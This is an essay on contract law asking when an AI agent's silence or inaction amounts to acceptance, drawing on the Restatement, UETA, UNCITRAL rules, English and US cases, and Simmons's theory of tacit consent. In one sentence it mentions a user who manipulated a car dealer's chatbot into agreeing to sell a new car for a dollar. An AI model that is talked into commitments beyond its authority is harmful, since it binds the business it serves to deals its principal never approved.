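# When an AI agent's inaction should and should not count as agreement

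## What does it mean for an AI agent to agree by doing nothing?

AI agents are programs built on AI models that take actions, such as buying, booking or negotiating, for a person or firm, called the principal. The other party to the deal is the counterparty. Agents and people send each other many messages that call for an answer, and some never get one. Contract law has old rules about when failing to answer can bind someone, and legislators have added newer rules about contracts that computers make. Together, these rules barely cover cases where a computer does nothing.

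Suppose a packaging supplier sells to a manufacturer under a yearly contract, and each firm leaves routine correspondence to an AI agent. The contract doesn't let the supplier raise the price without the manufacturer's agreement. The supplier's agent writes to the manufacturer's agent that the annual price will rise 8% unless the manufacturer objects within 24 hours. No reply comes by the deadline, and the supplier's system records the new price as agreed. Does the manufacturer now owe 8% more?

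### How the law decides that someone agreed

A contract needs an offer and an acceptance, and a change to a contract generally does too. The *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, the American Law Institute's summary of US contract law, is not a statute, but courts often follow it. Its § 24, reproduced in Davis's *Contracts in United States Common Law*, defines an offer as a show of willingness to make a bargain that justifies the other person in thinking that their assent will conclude it. The supplier's message is an offer in this sense, even though it reads like an announcement, because a supplier with no right to raise the price can only propose an increase. The supplier is the offeror and the buyer is the offeree.

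Whether someone has accepted an offer depends on how their conduct looks to others. Williston wrote in *The Law Of Contracts* that modern law gives acts and words the meaning that a reasonable person present would put on them. A buyer who clicks "accept" while secretly planning never to pay has accepted. Inaction can also show assent under § 19(1) of the Restatement, which lists "failure to act" alongside words and other acts in the text reprinted in Open Casebook's *Assent*.

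Under § 19(2), a person's conduct counts as assent only if they intend to engage in the conduct and know or have reason to know that the other party may infer assent from it.

The intention that § 19(2) requires is only an intention to do the thing (here, to leave a message unanswered), which a person can have without wanting to be bound. But somebody, or some system whose actions the law attributes to somebody, must still have dealt with the message. A firm whose mail server was down all Tuesday intended nothing about the supplier's price. The supplier's plain statement of what it would infer from silence seems to help it meet the condition about inference, but a sentence in an offer is not enough to turn silence into assent. If it were, anyone could impose contracts on strangers by email, so § 69 of the Restatement limits acceptance by silence to a few situations.

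### Whose conduct is it?

No one at either firm did anything on Tuesday or Wednesday, so any conduct was the software's. The word "agent" is misleading here because it has different meanings in law and computer science, which Riedl and Desai (2025) compare in *AI Agents and the Law*. In law, agency is a fiduciary relationship, in which the agent must act for the principal's benefit. It arises when a principal assents to someone acting on their behalf and under their control, and that person agrees to do so. Software doesn't agree to anything, and the penalties that discipline human agents don't work on it. In computer science, an agent is an artificial entity that changes its environment in pursuit of a specified objective. Riedl and Desai argue that computer scientists have neglected loyalty and the position of third parties who deal with the agent, both of which are central to agency law.

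An AI agent is therefore not a party to the contract, and on the usual view it is not a legal agent either. Its acts still bind its principal, but lawyers explain this in different ways. *Artificial acceptance* (2026), by the English law firm Cripps, treats the AI system as the user's instrument, so the terms it accepts bind the user. Rida's *When an AI Agent Says ‘I Agree,’ Who’s Consenting?* (2025) concludes that under European law the user answers only for acts within the authority they gave, or appeared to third parties to have given. The Australian firm Gilbert + Tobin describes two further theories. Lauren Scholz would treat algorithms as "constructive agents", which would apply agency law to them without making them legal persons. Oliver holds that anyone who deploys an AI program to make contracts makes an open offer on whatever terms the program offers.

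These theories mostly give the same result when an agent expressly says yes, but they give different results when it stays silent. If the agent is an instrument, its inaction looks like no conduct at all. If authority is the test, the agent's silence could bind the buyer only if the buyer had given it power to accept offers by not answering, which few people would think to grant. Oliver's open offer covers terms that the buyer's program puts forward, and the program never put forward the 8%. Constructive agency would apply the existing law on human agents who fail to reply.

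Gilbert + Tobin also describes a Singapore dispute, Quoine v B2C2, that bears on where to look for intention. A fault on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange led trading programs to make deals at about 250 times the market rate. Quoine cancelled the trades and pleaded mistake. The courts treated the programs as machines and asked what their programmer had known. Under that approach, a court considering the price notice would check whether someone had configured the buyer's agent to leave such messages unanswered. The approach is a weaker guide for agents built on language models, because the trading programs were deterministic, whereas nobody writes a line of code that makes a language model leave a particular email unanswered.

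### Statutes about actions

The main US rules on automated contracts are in the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), or UETA, a model statute for the states. Under § 14(1), the parties' "electronic agents" may form a contract by interacting even if no individual knew of or reviewed what they did. Under § 14(2), an electronic agent and an individual may also form a contract, including when the individual takes actions they are free to refuse and has reason to know that these will cause the agent to complete the deal. Nobody needs to have intended the particular contract because, according to the accompanying comment, "the requisite intention flows from the programing and use of the machine." The drafters regarded such programs as tools, but they foresaw software that learns from experience and left courts room to adjust.

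According to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI* (2025), every state except New York has adopted UETA. The federal E-SIGN Act (*Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce* in the U.S. Code) covers interstate and foreign commerce. Under § 7001(h), a contract cannot be denied legal effect solely because electronic agents took part in forming it, as long as their actions are legally attributable to the person to be bound.

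The international parallel is the Model Law on Automated Contracting, which the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law adopted in July 2024 and published with a guide for legislators (UNCITRAL, 2025). Article 5 resembles the E-SIGN rule. Article 7 attributes an automated system's action by whatever procedure the parties agreed on. If they agreed on none, it attributes the action to the person who uses the system for that purpose. A surprising outcome alone does not defeat the attribution. Under the optional article 8, however, a counterparty may not rely on an action that the user could not reasonably have expected if the counterparty knew or ought to have known that the user did not expect it.

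All these texts refer to actions. The U.S. Code defines an electronic agent as a program used to "initiate an action or respond" without human review at the time, and UETA's definition is nearly the same. A buyer's agent that sent nothing neither initiated an action nor responded. UNCITRAL's guide describes an action a little more broadly, as any operation of the system on which a party may wish to rely. This is ordinarily an output, and it includes the outcome of a decision-making process. An agent that assessed the price notice and ended its run with the result "no reply needed" has arguably performed such an operation, but an agent that never ran has not.

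If a court accepted the argument, Article 7 would attribute the non-reply to the buyer but leave its legal consequences to other law. During the drafting, UNCITRAL's delegates discussed a rule for inferring a user's state of mind from the system's design and the circumstances of its use, which is close to what § 19(2) would need. They dropped the rule and left the matter to judges.

The American drafters left the same gap on purpose. They wrote in their prefatory note that UETA is "NOT a general contracting statute", and Proskauer reads both US acts as giving no rules on how parties form an agreement. The acts do rule out one objection to a contract, that no human took part in forming it. The example closest to inaction in the UETA comments is a visitor who gets into a website without identifying herself or indicating agreement to anything, and the drafters found that this creates no legal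 relationship. Parties can fill the gap by agreeing in advance what a missing reply means. The European Law Institute's *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting and Digital Assistants*, a project running until March 2027 in collaboration with UNCITRAL, would be a good place for such a clause.

### Five explanations for one missing reply

According to the supplier's log, the supplier sent a message on Tuesday and had received nothing by Wednesday. Several different events at the buyer's end would produce the same log.

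The buyer's agent may have processed the notice and deliberately left it unanswered, either because a manager told it to or because the model's output was that no answer was needed. A manager's instruction is the clearest case of an intention to stay silent, which § 19(2) requires. Even then, the silence is ambiguous, since many managers ignore a price notice because they think it isn't binding.

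Nobody may have read the message, perhaps because the buyer's agent checks that inbox only on Mondays. Under UETA § 15, an electronic record is received when it enters a system that the recipient uses for messages of that type, in a form the system can process, even if no individual is aware of it. The supplier can therefore probably prove receipt. This may help to show that the buyer had reason to know what the supplier would infer from silence, but it does not establish that the buyer intended to stay silent. UETA leaves the effect of a received record to other law.

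A technical failure can be worse because it can hide a refusal. For example, the buyer's agent writes an email rejecting the price increase, but an expired password stops it from being sent. The supplier's log then looks the same as if the buyer had chosen to let the price rise. An automatic delivery receipt adds to the confusion by suggesting that someone considered the notice. Under § 15(f), such a receipt proves that a record arrived but does not by itself prove that the content arrived intact.

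Continued use is a different case. Suppose the agent never answers but orders forty pallets the following Monday, as it does every Monday. Placing an order is an act, although people often describe this as silence, and under § 18 of the Restatement, beginning a performance can show assent. But the order doesn't necessarily show assent to the new price, because the buyer may be ordering at the old price under the old contract.

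Finally, the agent may have standing authority, which is permission given in advance for a defined class of actions. In January the purchasing director told it to accept any rise below 10% from existing suppliers. The director says nothing on Tuesday and doesn't need to, having already approved such rises. Rida divides delegation into levels. At the lowest, the user must explicitly approve every action. At the next, the agent may renew a subscription by itself within a spending cap. At a higher level, a European digital identity wallet could carry proof, which merchants can check, that X may spend up to €100 for Y.

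But standing authority settles matters only between the director and the agent. The supplier still has no answer until the agent sends one or acts. The law firm FBT Gibbons makes the related point that, in purchases, a standing instruction may show broad permission to deal in some category of goods without showing that the principal agreed to all the terms of a particular sale.

Proof matters as much as legal doctrine. The National Consumer Law Center's *Challenging Electronic Assent* notes that whoever wants to enforce an agreement bears the burden of proving it. In this dispute that is the supplier, but the evidence that would show whether the agent chose not to reply or crashed is in the buyer's instructions and error logs. FBT Gibbons advises companies to keep logs that separately record the user's instructions, the system's own inferences, the merchant's terms and the agent's final acceptance.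 An agent that does not reply may leave no trace in those logs unless its developer made it log decisions not to answer.

### Who is silent towards whom

In the price notice example, one agent is silent towards another. UETA § 14(1) allows two agents to form a contract, so the obstacle is that the silent agent took no action, not that the exchange was automated. The twenty-four-hour deadline is also odd, because software needs much less time than that, while people who might want to overrule it could need more.

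An agent can also be silent towards a human counterparty. Suppose a customer writes to a furniture shop's agent that he will take the display sofa for £200 unless the shop objects by Friday, and the agent, which its developer built to answer questions about delivery, doesn't reply. Gilbert + Tobin describes a US user who got a car dealer's chatbot to agree to sell him a new car for a dollar. Unlike the furniture shop's agent, that chatbot produced words of acceptance. If silence were enough, the user could have skipped the trick and emailed every dealer in the country an offer that took effect unless the dealer objected. The reasoning behind UNCITRAL's article 8 weighs firmly against such a buyer, since he would know that no dealer expects to sell cars that way.

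A person can also be silent towards a company's agent, for example when it has told her that her subscription will renew at a higher price unless she replies. § 14(2) of UETA mentions an individual who performs actions, and not replying is hardly an action, although the word "including" leaves the provision open to other cases. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* points to a safeguard in the same act, which lets individuals avoid a transaction if they had no opportunity to prevent or correct an error. But that safeguard concerns errors in electronic records, and someone who sent nothing has no mistaken record to undo. If the law did count her silence as agreement, UETA would seem to give her less help than it gives a customer who pressed the wrong button.

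The remaining case is a principal's silence toward their own agent. The buyer's agent forwards the price notice to the purchasing director, who this time has given no standing instruction, and asks whether to accept. The director is on a plane and doesn't answer. Whether the agent can accept now depends on its authority. Riedl and Desai explain that a human agent has implied authority to do what they reasonably understand the task to need, so someone told to send a document overnight may pick the courier. Committing the firm to pay 8% more for a year is a much bigger decision. If the agent accepts anyway, the director may still approve the deal afterwards, which lawyers call ratification. If the agent waits, it sends the supplier nothing, and at the end of Wednesday the supplier's system records consent, even though the silence only meant that the director was on a plane.

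## When does contract law treat silence as acceptance?

The leading English case on silence is *Felthouse v Bindley* (1862). Paul Felthouse thought he had bought a horse from his nephew John for £30, but John thought the price was 30 guineas (£31 10s). Felthouse offered to split the difference at £30 15s and added, "If I hear no more about him, I consider the horse mine". John didn't reply, but when he auctioned his farm stock, he told the auctioneer, William Bindley, that the horse was already sold. Bindley sold it by mistake. Felthouse sued him for conversion (dealing with someone else's property as if it were your own), so he had to prove that the horse had become his before the auction.

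The uncle lost. Mr Justice Willes accepted that John had intended his uncle to have the horse at that price, but John hadn't told his uncle so or done anything to bind himself. The uncle had no right to impose a sale that would go through unless John wrote to refuse it. The rule is that an offeror cannot force the other side to reject an offer to avoid being bound by it. Lawyers sometimes shorten this to "silence cannot be acceptance", which is broader than what the court decided. If the packaging supplier's agent writes "unless you object within 24 hours", the manufacturer's agent is not obliged to respond.

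The result is harder to defend than the rule. John wanted the sale and acted as though it had happened, so nobody was forcing it on him. C. Miller argued similarly in the *Modern Law Review* in 1972 that the court got the case wrong, but *Fairline Shipping Corp v Adamson*, an English judgment reported in 1975, cast doubt on that argument. Even in 1862, Mr Justice Keating said that a dispute between the uncle and the nephew would have been more difficult.

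English courts are readier to find acceptance when the silent party started the process. In *Rust v Abbey Life Assurance Co Ltd* (1979), Rust applied to invest in property bonds and enclosed a cheque. The insurer allocated units to her and sent a policy, and she raised no objection for some seven months. The Court of Appeal decided the case mainly on the ground that the parties had already made a contract when the insurer responded to her application. Lord Justice Brandon thought that, even if they had not, her seven months of silence and inaction led inevitably to the inference that she had accepted the policy. He relied on the history of the transaction and said that silence in many cases is no evidence of acceptance. If an AI agent applied for insurance for a small business, paid the first premium and filed the policy without comment, the business would probably be bound, as Rust was,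 mostly because of the application and the payment.

A promise to speak up may have a similar effect. *Acceptance by Silence and Consideration Reined In*, a note in *Lloyd's Maritime and Commercial Law Quarterly*, discusses *Re Selectmove*, in which a company proposed to pay its tax debts in instalments. The tax official said he needed his superiors' approval and would contact the company if the proposal was unacceptable. The company heard nothing for a while and argued that it had a deal. The Court of Appeal saw no reason in principle why silence couldn't count as acceptance when the offeree had undertaken to speak, but it didn't have to decide, because the official had no authority to bind the tax office. Customer-service software often sends this kind of message. If a shop's agent writes "we'll be in touch if there is any problem with your order", it has told the customer how to read its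 silence, and the shop may have to argue that the agent had no authority to write that.

### Taking a service without answering

In the United States, § 69 of the Restatement gives a closed list of the exceptions. The first, § 69(1)(a), covers an offeree who takes the benefit of offered services, had a reasonable opportunity to reject them, and had reason to know that the offeror expected payment. The first Restatement had much the same rule in its § 72, which Williams (1931) published with notes on Missouri cases in *Restatement of the Law of Contracts of the American Law Institute*. In the first Restatement's example, a violin teacher gives a child twenty lessons that the parent never requested. The parent has good reason to know that the teacher means to charge but says nothing until the lessons are over, so the parent has to pay.

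Even an offeree who says no at first may be bound if they then stand by while the work is done. In *Roger's Backhoe Service, Inc. v. Nichols* (Iowa Supreme Court, 2004, reproduced by FindLaw), a funeral director named Nichols was building a crematorium when the city demanded exploratory digging for an underground creek that might take the site's drainage. Nichols testified that he refused permission. The excavation firm dug for three days anyway, with his knowledge and in his presence, and the court held that he had to stop the digging if he didn't intend to pay for it. The creek turned out to be unusable, but the court still found that the digging benefited him because the city wouldn't let the project continue without it.

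The opportunity to reject has to be real. In the Ninth Circuit's *Reichert v. Rapid Investments, Inc.* (2022), a county jail confiscated Gary Moyer's cash when it booked him and returned it on a prepaid debit card, giving him no other option. The card came with terms written to bind anyone who accepted or used it, and a weekly fee began after three days whether he used it or not. The court held that neither keeping the card nor withdrawing money with it was assent. Moyer hadn't asked for the card, he had no dealings with the company in which he could object, and refusing would have required time or money. The court also doubted that he had received a benefit, because the money was his own.

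These cases give a fairly good idea of when an AI agent that takes data or computing time has taken a benefit. Suppose the agent queries a commercial database that charges for each query. Sending a query is an act, so this isn't pure silence, but the agent may never answer the offer in words. The Ninth Circuit quotes the principle from *Register.com v. Verio* (2004) that someone who decides to take a benefit while knowing the conditions attached to it accepts those conditions. Verio's software had been collecting data from a domain-name registrar, so there is authority that data can be a benefit and that a company can take it through a program. The first query is a less clear case if the price arrives with the data, because the agent had no chance to refuse. *Reichert* suggests that the agent owes nothing for that query, but by the fiftieth it no longer has that excuse.

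Unrequested data is different. If a vendor starts emailing market forecasts to the manufacturer's agent with a note that they cost $50 a month, the agent's mail system will store them automatically, which looks like keeping the unrequested card. Using the forecasts for three months to time the firm's purchases looks more like the violin lessons. Williams's notes also include *Austin v. Burge* (1911), in which a man kept collecting a newspaper from the post office after his subscription expired and had to pay for it. An agent that keeps downloading from a data feed after the subscription lapses is doing nearly the same thing, but extending the newspaper case to a feed is still an inference, since the publisher loses no physical copy.

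With computing time, it matters what the user would lose by stopping. A cloud company announces that the free trial has ended and that each further hour costs $2, and the agent leaves its job running. If a single command would end the job without any loss to the user, the user resembles Nichols watching the excavator. But if the company also holds the user's files and will release them only through the paid service, the user resembles Moyer. I know of no decision that would settle either example.

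Nichols also saw the digging himself, whereas a price notice may be processed by software without any person seeing it. Under the Restatement, it is enough that the offeree had "reason to know" that the offeror expected payment. New Mexico's model jury instruction, *Acceptance; when silence is acceptance* (1991), requires that the offeree took the benefit "knowing" that the offeror expected payment, so a jury there would have to decide whether a firm knows what only its AI agent has read.

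### Silence intended as a yes

Under § 69(1)(b), silence is acceptance if the offeror has indicated that silence is enough and the offeree stays silent intending to accept. The first Restatement gives an example in which A offers to sell B, for $250, a horse already in B's possession, and writes that B's silence alone will operate as acceptance. If B stays silent intending to accept, the horse is B's and B owes $250. Without that intent there is no contract, even though A sees the same silence. *Felthouse* might well have gone the other way under this rule, because the uncle had invited acceptance by silence and John wanted the sale.

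Contract law otherwise goes by outward signs, so it is odd that an offeree's unexpressed intention to accept can make silence an acceptance when the offeror has invited it. Braucher, the Second Restatement's chief drafter, recalls in his 1964 report, *Offer and Acceptance in the Second Restatement*, that the legal scholar Karl Llewellyn called giving effect to this intention "almost lewd" for that reason. The drafters kept the rule anyway. Williston had already argued that silence alone can't bind the offeree, who has a right to ignore the offer, but that if they meant to accept and the offeror authorised acceptance by silence, no requirement of a contract is missing. The rule does let the offeree watch the market for a week and then announce what their silence meant, but according to the Restatement's comment, an offeror who invited acceptance by silence can't complain about the uncertainty.

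When the silent party uses software, intention is easiest to find if a manager reads the price notice and tells the agent to let it stand as agreed, because the manager has the intention and the agent merely carries it out. A general setting, such as "accept rises under 10% from existing suppliers by not objecting", is nearly as strong. The UETA comment quoted earlier finds the necessary intention in how people program and use a machine, which supports looking to whoever chose the setting. But the comment was about programs that act, so applying it to a program that stays silent is a modest inference.

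A language model may also produce the intention to accept, or something resembling it, by itself. Suppose the log contains the line "8% is acceptable; no reply required", but no person at the firm had considered the matter. If the law treats the agent as only an instrument, the line is an output and the firm intended nothing, but if it treats the agent like a human employee with authority to agree prices, the line is good evidence that the firm accepted. The question is open, but the line should probably count only if someone had given the agent power to accept offers this way. Otherwise a supplier could hold the buyer to a contract by finding a sentence in a log that the buyer's managers had never seen.

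If the agent crashed, nobody intended its silence as acceptance, so § 69(1)(b) can't apply. The case is only slightly harder if the agent crashed halfway through accepting. Under the Restatement's comment on § 50, in Open Casebook's *Common law contract formation*, the acts that make up the promise must be complete even where § 69 makes it unnecessary to tell the offeror. An agent that had drafted an approval for the finance system when the power failed therefore probably hadn't accepted.

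Williston went a little further. He thought that a person who keeps silent, knowing that the other side will misread the silence, should perhaps lose the right to deny its natural reading, because a single word would have prevented the mistake. Extending this reasoning to make AI agents answer everything would burden recipients, even though agents can reply with almost no effort, because offers have become just as easy to send. A seller could have software send a million of them overnight, and a rule that punished silence would make every recipient run software to refuse them. The Restatement, which the Ninth Circuit quotes on this point in *Reichert*, still lets the offeree stay silent.

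### Previous dealings and the duty to speak

Section 69(1)(c) is the exception most likely to apply to an idle AI agent, because it doesn't depend on what the offeree intended. It applies where it is reasonable, because of previous dealings or otherwise, that the offeree should notify the offeror if they do not intend to accept. Under the first Restatement, the test was whether the offeree gave the offeror reason to understand silence as a sign of assent, and whether the offeror did understand it that way. According to Braucher, the drafters changed the wording to match judges' habit of asking whether there was a "duty to speak".

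The standard example is *Hobbs v. Massasoit Whip Co.* (1893), which Open Textbooks reprints in *Silence as Acceptance* (2016). Hobbs sent eel skins to a whip maker, which kept them for some months without replying, until they were destroyed, and then refused to pay. The company had taken and paid for skins he sent in the same way four or five times before. Oliver Wendell Holmes, then a Massachusetts judge, agreed that a stranger can't turn someone into a buyer by sending them goods, but Hobbs was not a stranger, and there was in effect a standing offer for skins over 22 inches long. Sending them therefore imposed a duty on the company to act. A jury could treat its silence, together with keeping the skins for an unreasonable time, as acceptance, regardless of what the company was actually thinking.

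The words "or otherwise" cover duties that arise without a history of similar deals. In the Tennessee Supreme Court's *Cole-McIntyre-Norfleet Co. v. Holloway* (1919), a wholesaler's salesman took a shopkeeper's order for goods including 50 barrels of meal. The form didn't bind the wholesaler until its Memphis office accepted, but the shopkeeper couldn't withdraw. The wholesaler said nothing for about 60 days, though its salesman visited the shopkeeper every week. Prices rose by about half in that time. When the shopkeeper asked for the meal, the wholesaler told him it had never accepted the order. The court held that the delay was an acceptance. Otherwise a seller could solicit orders, hold customers to them, and wait to see which became profitable.

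This applies easily to AI agents that sell. Suppose a shop's agent invites orders "subject to confirmation", takes a customer's irrevocable order and then sends nothing while the price rises. *Cole-McIntyre* is direct authority against the shop, because the decision depended on how the seller did business, not on what any employee intended. How long the shop has to reply is less certain. The court treated reasonableness as a question of fact and considered how quickly the goods would spoil and how many chances the seller had to reply. A selling agent could reply at any moment, and some things it sells, such as advertising slots, lose all their value within minutes. The time to reply might shrink from sixty days for meal to an hour for an advertising slot, though that is a guess.

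Courts don't find a duty to speak whenever a reply would have helped. Estates Gazette reports an English property dispute in which one side wanted to postpone completion and the other side's solicitor didn't reply with his clients' instructions. The appeal court held that he had no duty to reply that day, and that no reasonably competent solicitor would have read his silence as agreement. An AI agent waiting for its principal's decision is in a similar position, at least if the other side knows that the agent has to ask.

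The Uniform Commercial Code (UCC), the model statute behind most US sales law, defines a course of dealing as previous conduct between the parties that fairly establishes a common basis for understanding what they say and do. That definition doesn't require a person to have thought about each transaction, so a log of past automatic replies can probably qualify. But such a log usually shows that the parties accept by replying, which doesn't help establish that silence is acceptance. In *Vogt v. Madden*, according to Lexplug, a landlord and a tenant farmer had agreed on two earlier years by express oral consent, and the court held that the landlord's silence about a third year was not acceptance. If the manufacturer's agent has answered "accepted" to every price notice since 2024 and then sends nothing, its history suggests that something went wrong or that the answer this time was no.

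An automatic receipt is even weaker evidence of acceptance. In *Corinthian Pharmaceutical v. Lederle Laboratories* (1989), a Southern District of Indiana case, a drug distributor learned that the price of a vaccine would rise the next day and rushed to order 1,000 vials through the manufacturer's computerised telephone line, which issued a tracking number. According to The IT Law Wiki's *Corinthian Pharmaceutical Systems v. Leder Laboratories*, the court held that the order was only an offer and that the tracking number did not accept it. Repeated tracking numbers would not have established that silence meant acceptance either.

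The log that would help the supplier shows that notices went unanswered and that the manufacturer then paid the higher prices. That pattern resembles Hobbs's eel-skin shipments, but the number of entries may be misleading. The company had a separate chance to object to each of Hobbs's four or five shipments, whereas two agents can produce 4,000 identical exchanges in an afternoon because of one setting that nobody has looked at. A court should probably treat those exchanges as one decision. It should also disregard how the manufacturer's agent treats other suppliers, unless the practice is a custom of the trade. In *Cole-McIntyre*, the court gave no weight to evidence that some Memphis wholesalers always filled orders unless they notified the buyer, because that evidence did not establish a custom.

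Silence about a bill can also have legal consequences without creating a contract. Williams cites *Powell v. Pacific Railroad* (1877) for the rule that a debtor who receives a statement of account and doesn't answer within a reasonable time is taken to admit that it is correct. An agent that files invoices unread could therefore weaken its principal's position in a dispute over how much is owed, though the principal could still argue that it never agreed to buy anything.

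### Property and delivered goods

Section 69(2) deals with an offeree who treats the offeror's property as their own. The first Restatement's example is a one-volume Shakespeare that a seller posts to B, asking for $6.50 if B wants it. If B gives the book to his wife, he owes the money. If he puts it on a shelf to await collection, there is no contract. Consumer law now changes the result for many unordered goods, and the second Restatement excludes offered terms that are "manifestly unreasonable". An AI agent running a warehouse could trigger this rule by sending an unordered pallet to the production line, but leaving the pallet on the loading dock would not trigger it, because the rule concerns acts.

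Inaction is much riskier once there is a contract and the goods have arrived. Under UCC § 2-606(1)(b), a buyer accepts goods by failing to reject them effectively after a reasonable opportunity to inspect them. To reject effectively, the buyer must act within a reasonable time after delivery and notify the seller. Accepting goods differs from accepting an offer. It means the buyer takes the goods as performance of the contract and owes the price. The buyer may still claim damages for defects, but *A Unified Rationale* (2009), in the *San Diego Law Review*, describes another risk under § 2-607(3)(a). A buyer who doesn't notify the seller within a reasonable time after they discovered or should have discovered a breach loses every remedy.

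If the manufacturer's agent handles deliveries and ignores a warehouse report that the cartons are the wrong size, the manufacturer will eventually have accepted the cartons, even if no one there intended to. This result follows from the text of the statute, and only the timing is uncertain. If cameras inspect every pallet on arrival and the agent has the results in seconds, a court might decide that the reasonable time to complain is shorter.

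Sales on approval work in a similar way. According to Williston's treatise (*Sec 91 When Silence And Inaction May Amount To Assent*, reproduced by Chest of Books), a buyer who keeps such goods beyond a reasonable time agrees to buy them. An agent that orders office chairs on a 30-day trial and never sends the return notice has bought them. In these cases the customer agreed in advance to an arrangement in which silence would matter, but no such agreement preceded the supplier's price notice.

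### International sales and German merchants

The United Nations sales convention, the CISG, governs many sales of goods between businesses in different countries. Under its article 18(1), silence or inactivity does not "in itself" amount to acceptance. Article 2.1.6 of the UNIDROIT Principles, a non-binding set of rules for international commercial contracts, uses the same words. The words "in itself" allow an earlier agreement, a trade usage or a practice between the parties to make silence count as acceptance. A trade usage can also make an ambiguous act count as acceptance. In a US case summarised by CISG-online, a drug maker alleged that suppliers in its industry accept a proposal by providing a reference letter, and the court held that this could support a finding of acceptance under the convention.

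The official comment on the UNIDROIT article gives two examples about wine that bear on the price notice. In the first, a party proposes new terms for a supply contract that is about to expire and writes that it will assume agreement if it hears nothing by the end of November. The other party dislikes the terms and doesn't reply, so there is no new contract. In the second, a supplier has regularly filled a customer's orders without confirming them. It then receives a large order for the New Year and neither replies nor delivers. The supplier is in breach because, under the parties' practice, its silence was an acceptance. The same reasoning should apply if AI agents ran both sides, although neither text mentions them in this context.

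Germany goes further for merchants whose trade involves managing other people's affairs, such as freight forwarders, commission agents and banks. Under § 362 of the German Commercial Code, such a merchant must reply without undue delay to an offer to handle business of that kind if the offer comes from someone with whom it has a business relationship or to whom it has offered its services. Otherwise, its silence counts as acceptance. Selling packaging would not by itself bring a business under the rule.

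Suppose a regular customer writes to a Hamburg freight forwarder's AI agent, asking the firm to arrange the shipment of two containers, and the agent misfiles the message. The statute makes the forwarder's silence an acceptance, so the customer doesn't need a record of earlier silent acceptances or proof that anyone meant to agree. The forwarder's best argument would be that it wasn't to blame for the delay, because German law defines "without undue delay" as without culpable delay. An outage that the firm couldn't have prevented might excuse it for a time. A badly configured inbox probably wouldn't, since the firm chose to let software receive its customers' orders.

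## What must be true for silence to be evidence of agreement?

The German statute binds the freight forwarder even if its silence meant nothing. Most other rules on silence depend on what the offeror could reasonably infer from it, which depends on why the other side didn't answer. The American philosopher A. John Simmons worked out when that inference is sound in a 1976 article, which he revised for *Moral Principles and Political Obligations* (1979). Simmons was testing the old claim that people consent to their government by living under it, but his conditions also work for a price notice.

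### Simmons's five conditions

For Simmons, to consent is to give someone a special right to act where normally only you are free to act. In his main example, the chairman of a company closes a board meeting by announcing that the next one will be on Tuesday instead of the usual Thursday, and that attendance will be mandatory. He asks for objections, and nobody speaks. By staying silent, the members give him a right he doesn't normally have, to move the meeting, and they now have to come on Tuesday. Simmons calls their consent tacit only because they expressed it by staying silent, and it binds them as much as shouting "aye" would have.

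On this account, silence is a sign of consent only if:

1. it is perfectly clear that the situation calls for consent, and the silent person is aware of this;
2. there is a definite period of reasonable length for objections, and the person knows how to object;
3. the person can tell when that period ends;
4. the way of objecting is reasonable and reasonably easy;
5. objecting would not have extremely damaging consequences for the person.

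The requirements about awareness, procedure and timing exclude people who stayed silent because they misunderstood the situation. The other two protect people who understood it and wanted to object. Simmons imagines a board whose traditions require objectors to turn a perfect back handspring, and a chairman who asks them to lop off an arm at the elbow. But a member who keeps quiet out of nervousness, or for fear of losing a lift to the station, has still consented. Simmons admits that he can't draw the line between these cases precisely. He also accepts that you could say people frightened into silence give genuine consent that doesn't bind them, but either way they have no obligation.

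The supplier's price notice does well on some of these points. It states a deadline, though perhaps too short a one if a person has to decide, and a one-line email is an easy way to object. Awareness is a bigger problem, because the manufacturer's agent may have filed the notice as a newsletter. If the agent has permission to read the inbox but not to send mail, it also can't object by email.

Simmons insists that consent must be intentional and calls binding unintentional consent "a patent absurdity". In *Unintentional Consent*, Terence Rajivan Edward disagrees, giving the example of a board member who is daydreaming when the chairman asks for objections. It would be quite ordinary to tell the daydreamer afterwards, "If you did not object, you consented." Edward suggests that consent should require responsibility instead of intention. The daydreamer is responsible for his silence because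 he could have listened.

A responsibility test is attractive for AI agents because it distinguishes a firm that never checks what its agent is doing from a firm whose network provider failed. But it requires a reason why the silent party should have been paying attention. The daydreamer had joined a board that treats silence as agreement, and Edward points out that joining could include agreeing that silence will count whatever the member intended. The manufacturer hasn't agreed to anything like that. Unless its dealings created a duty to speak, it isn't responsible for missing an email in the way the daydreamer is responsible for missing the chairman's question.

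Another reply to Simmons is closer to how a court would handle the problem. *Locke, Simmons, and Consent* (Davis, 2017) treats tacit consent as a reasonable presumption of actual consent, which the silent person can rebut. That could work for automated dealings where the parties have already agreed that silence matters, because a buyer whose agent crashed could use its error logs to rebut the presumption. *Tacit consent and political legitimacy* (Cíbik, 2022) defends a much looser definition, the absence of active dissent, as part of a theory of when governments are legitimate. Even if that definition works for governments, it would be a bad rule for contracts, because a crashed agent can't dissent and so would count as agreeing.

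### Silence at NATO

According to NATO's *The consultation process and Article 4*, the alliance makes all its decisions by consensus after its members consult each other. When it needs a written decision but national representatives can't yet give their governments' positions at the table, the Secretary General or a committee chair may circulate the text under a "silence procedure" (Atlantic Council, 2024). If no member objects in writing before the deadline, NATO treats the text as approved. If a member does object, which diplomats call breaking silence, the text normally goes back to the committee.

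This meets Simmons's conditions on awareness and timing about as well as any real arrangement could. The recipients are diplomats whose job includes reading such texts, and they usually know the subject from earlier talks. The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, a larger security body, adds two useful precautions in its 2006 rules. The chair has to propose the procedure at a meeting, where any state can refuse to use it. As soon as the period ends, the chair must also tell every state in writing whether the decision has passed. A government whose objection got lost would find out at once, whereas the supplier's system just records the new price.

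Pressure on dissenters is harder to judge. The US Congressional Research Service (2003) reports that Greece was very uncomfortable about going to war over Kosovo. NATO didn't ask Greece to vote for the war, only to object if it opposed the decision. Greece chose not to object because it knew its allies wanted to act. G. R. Berridge's textbook *Diplomacy* explains the silence procedure partly by this kind of pressure, since a government in the minority fears that an objection will make it look obstructive and leave it isolated.

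NATO eases the pressure a little by usually not publicly naming the countries that break silence. However, the Institute for National Strategic Studies (2003), part of the US National Defense University, notes that national positions may leak, sometimes from the objecting country itself. The institute also notes that NATO has no formal way to abstain. A government that dislikes a proposal but doesn't want to block it therefore has to stay silent, just like one that supports it. *To Protect the Pledge*, an article from Columbia University's *Journal of International Affairs*, counts this as an advantage because it lets governments save face.

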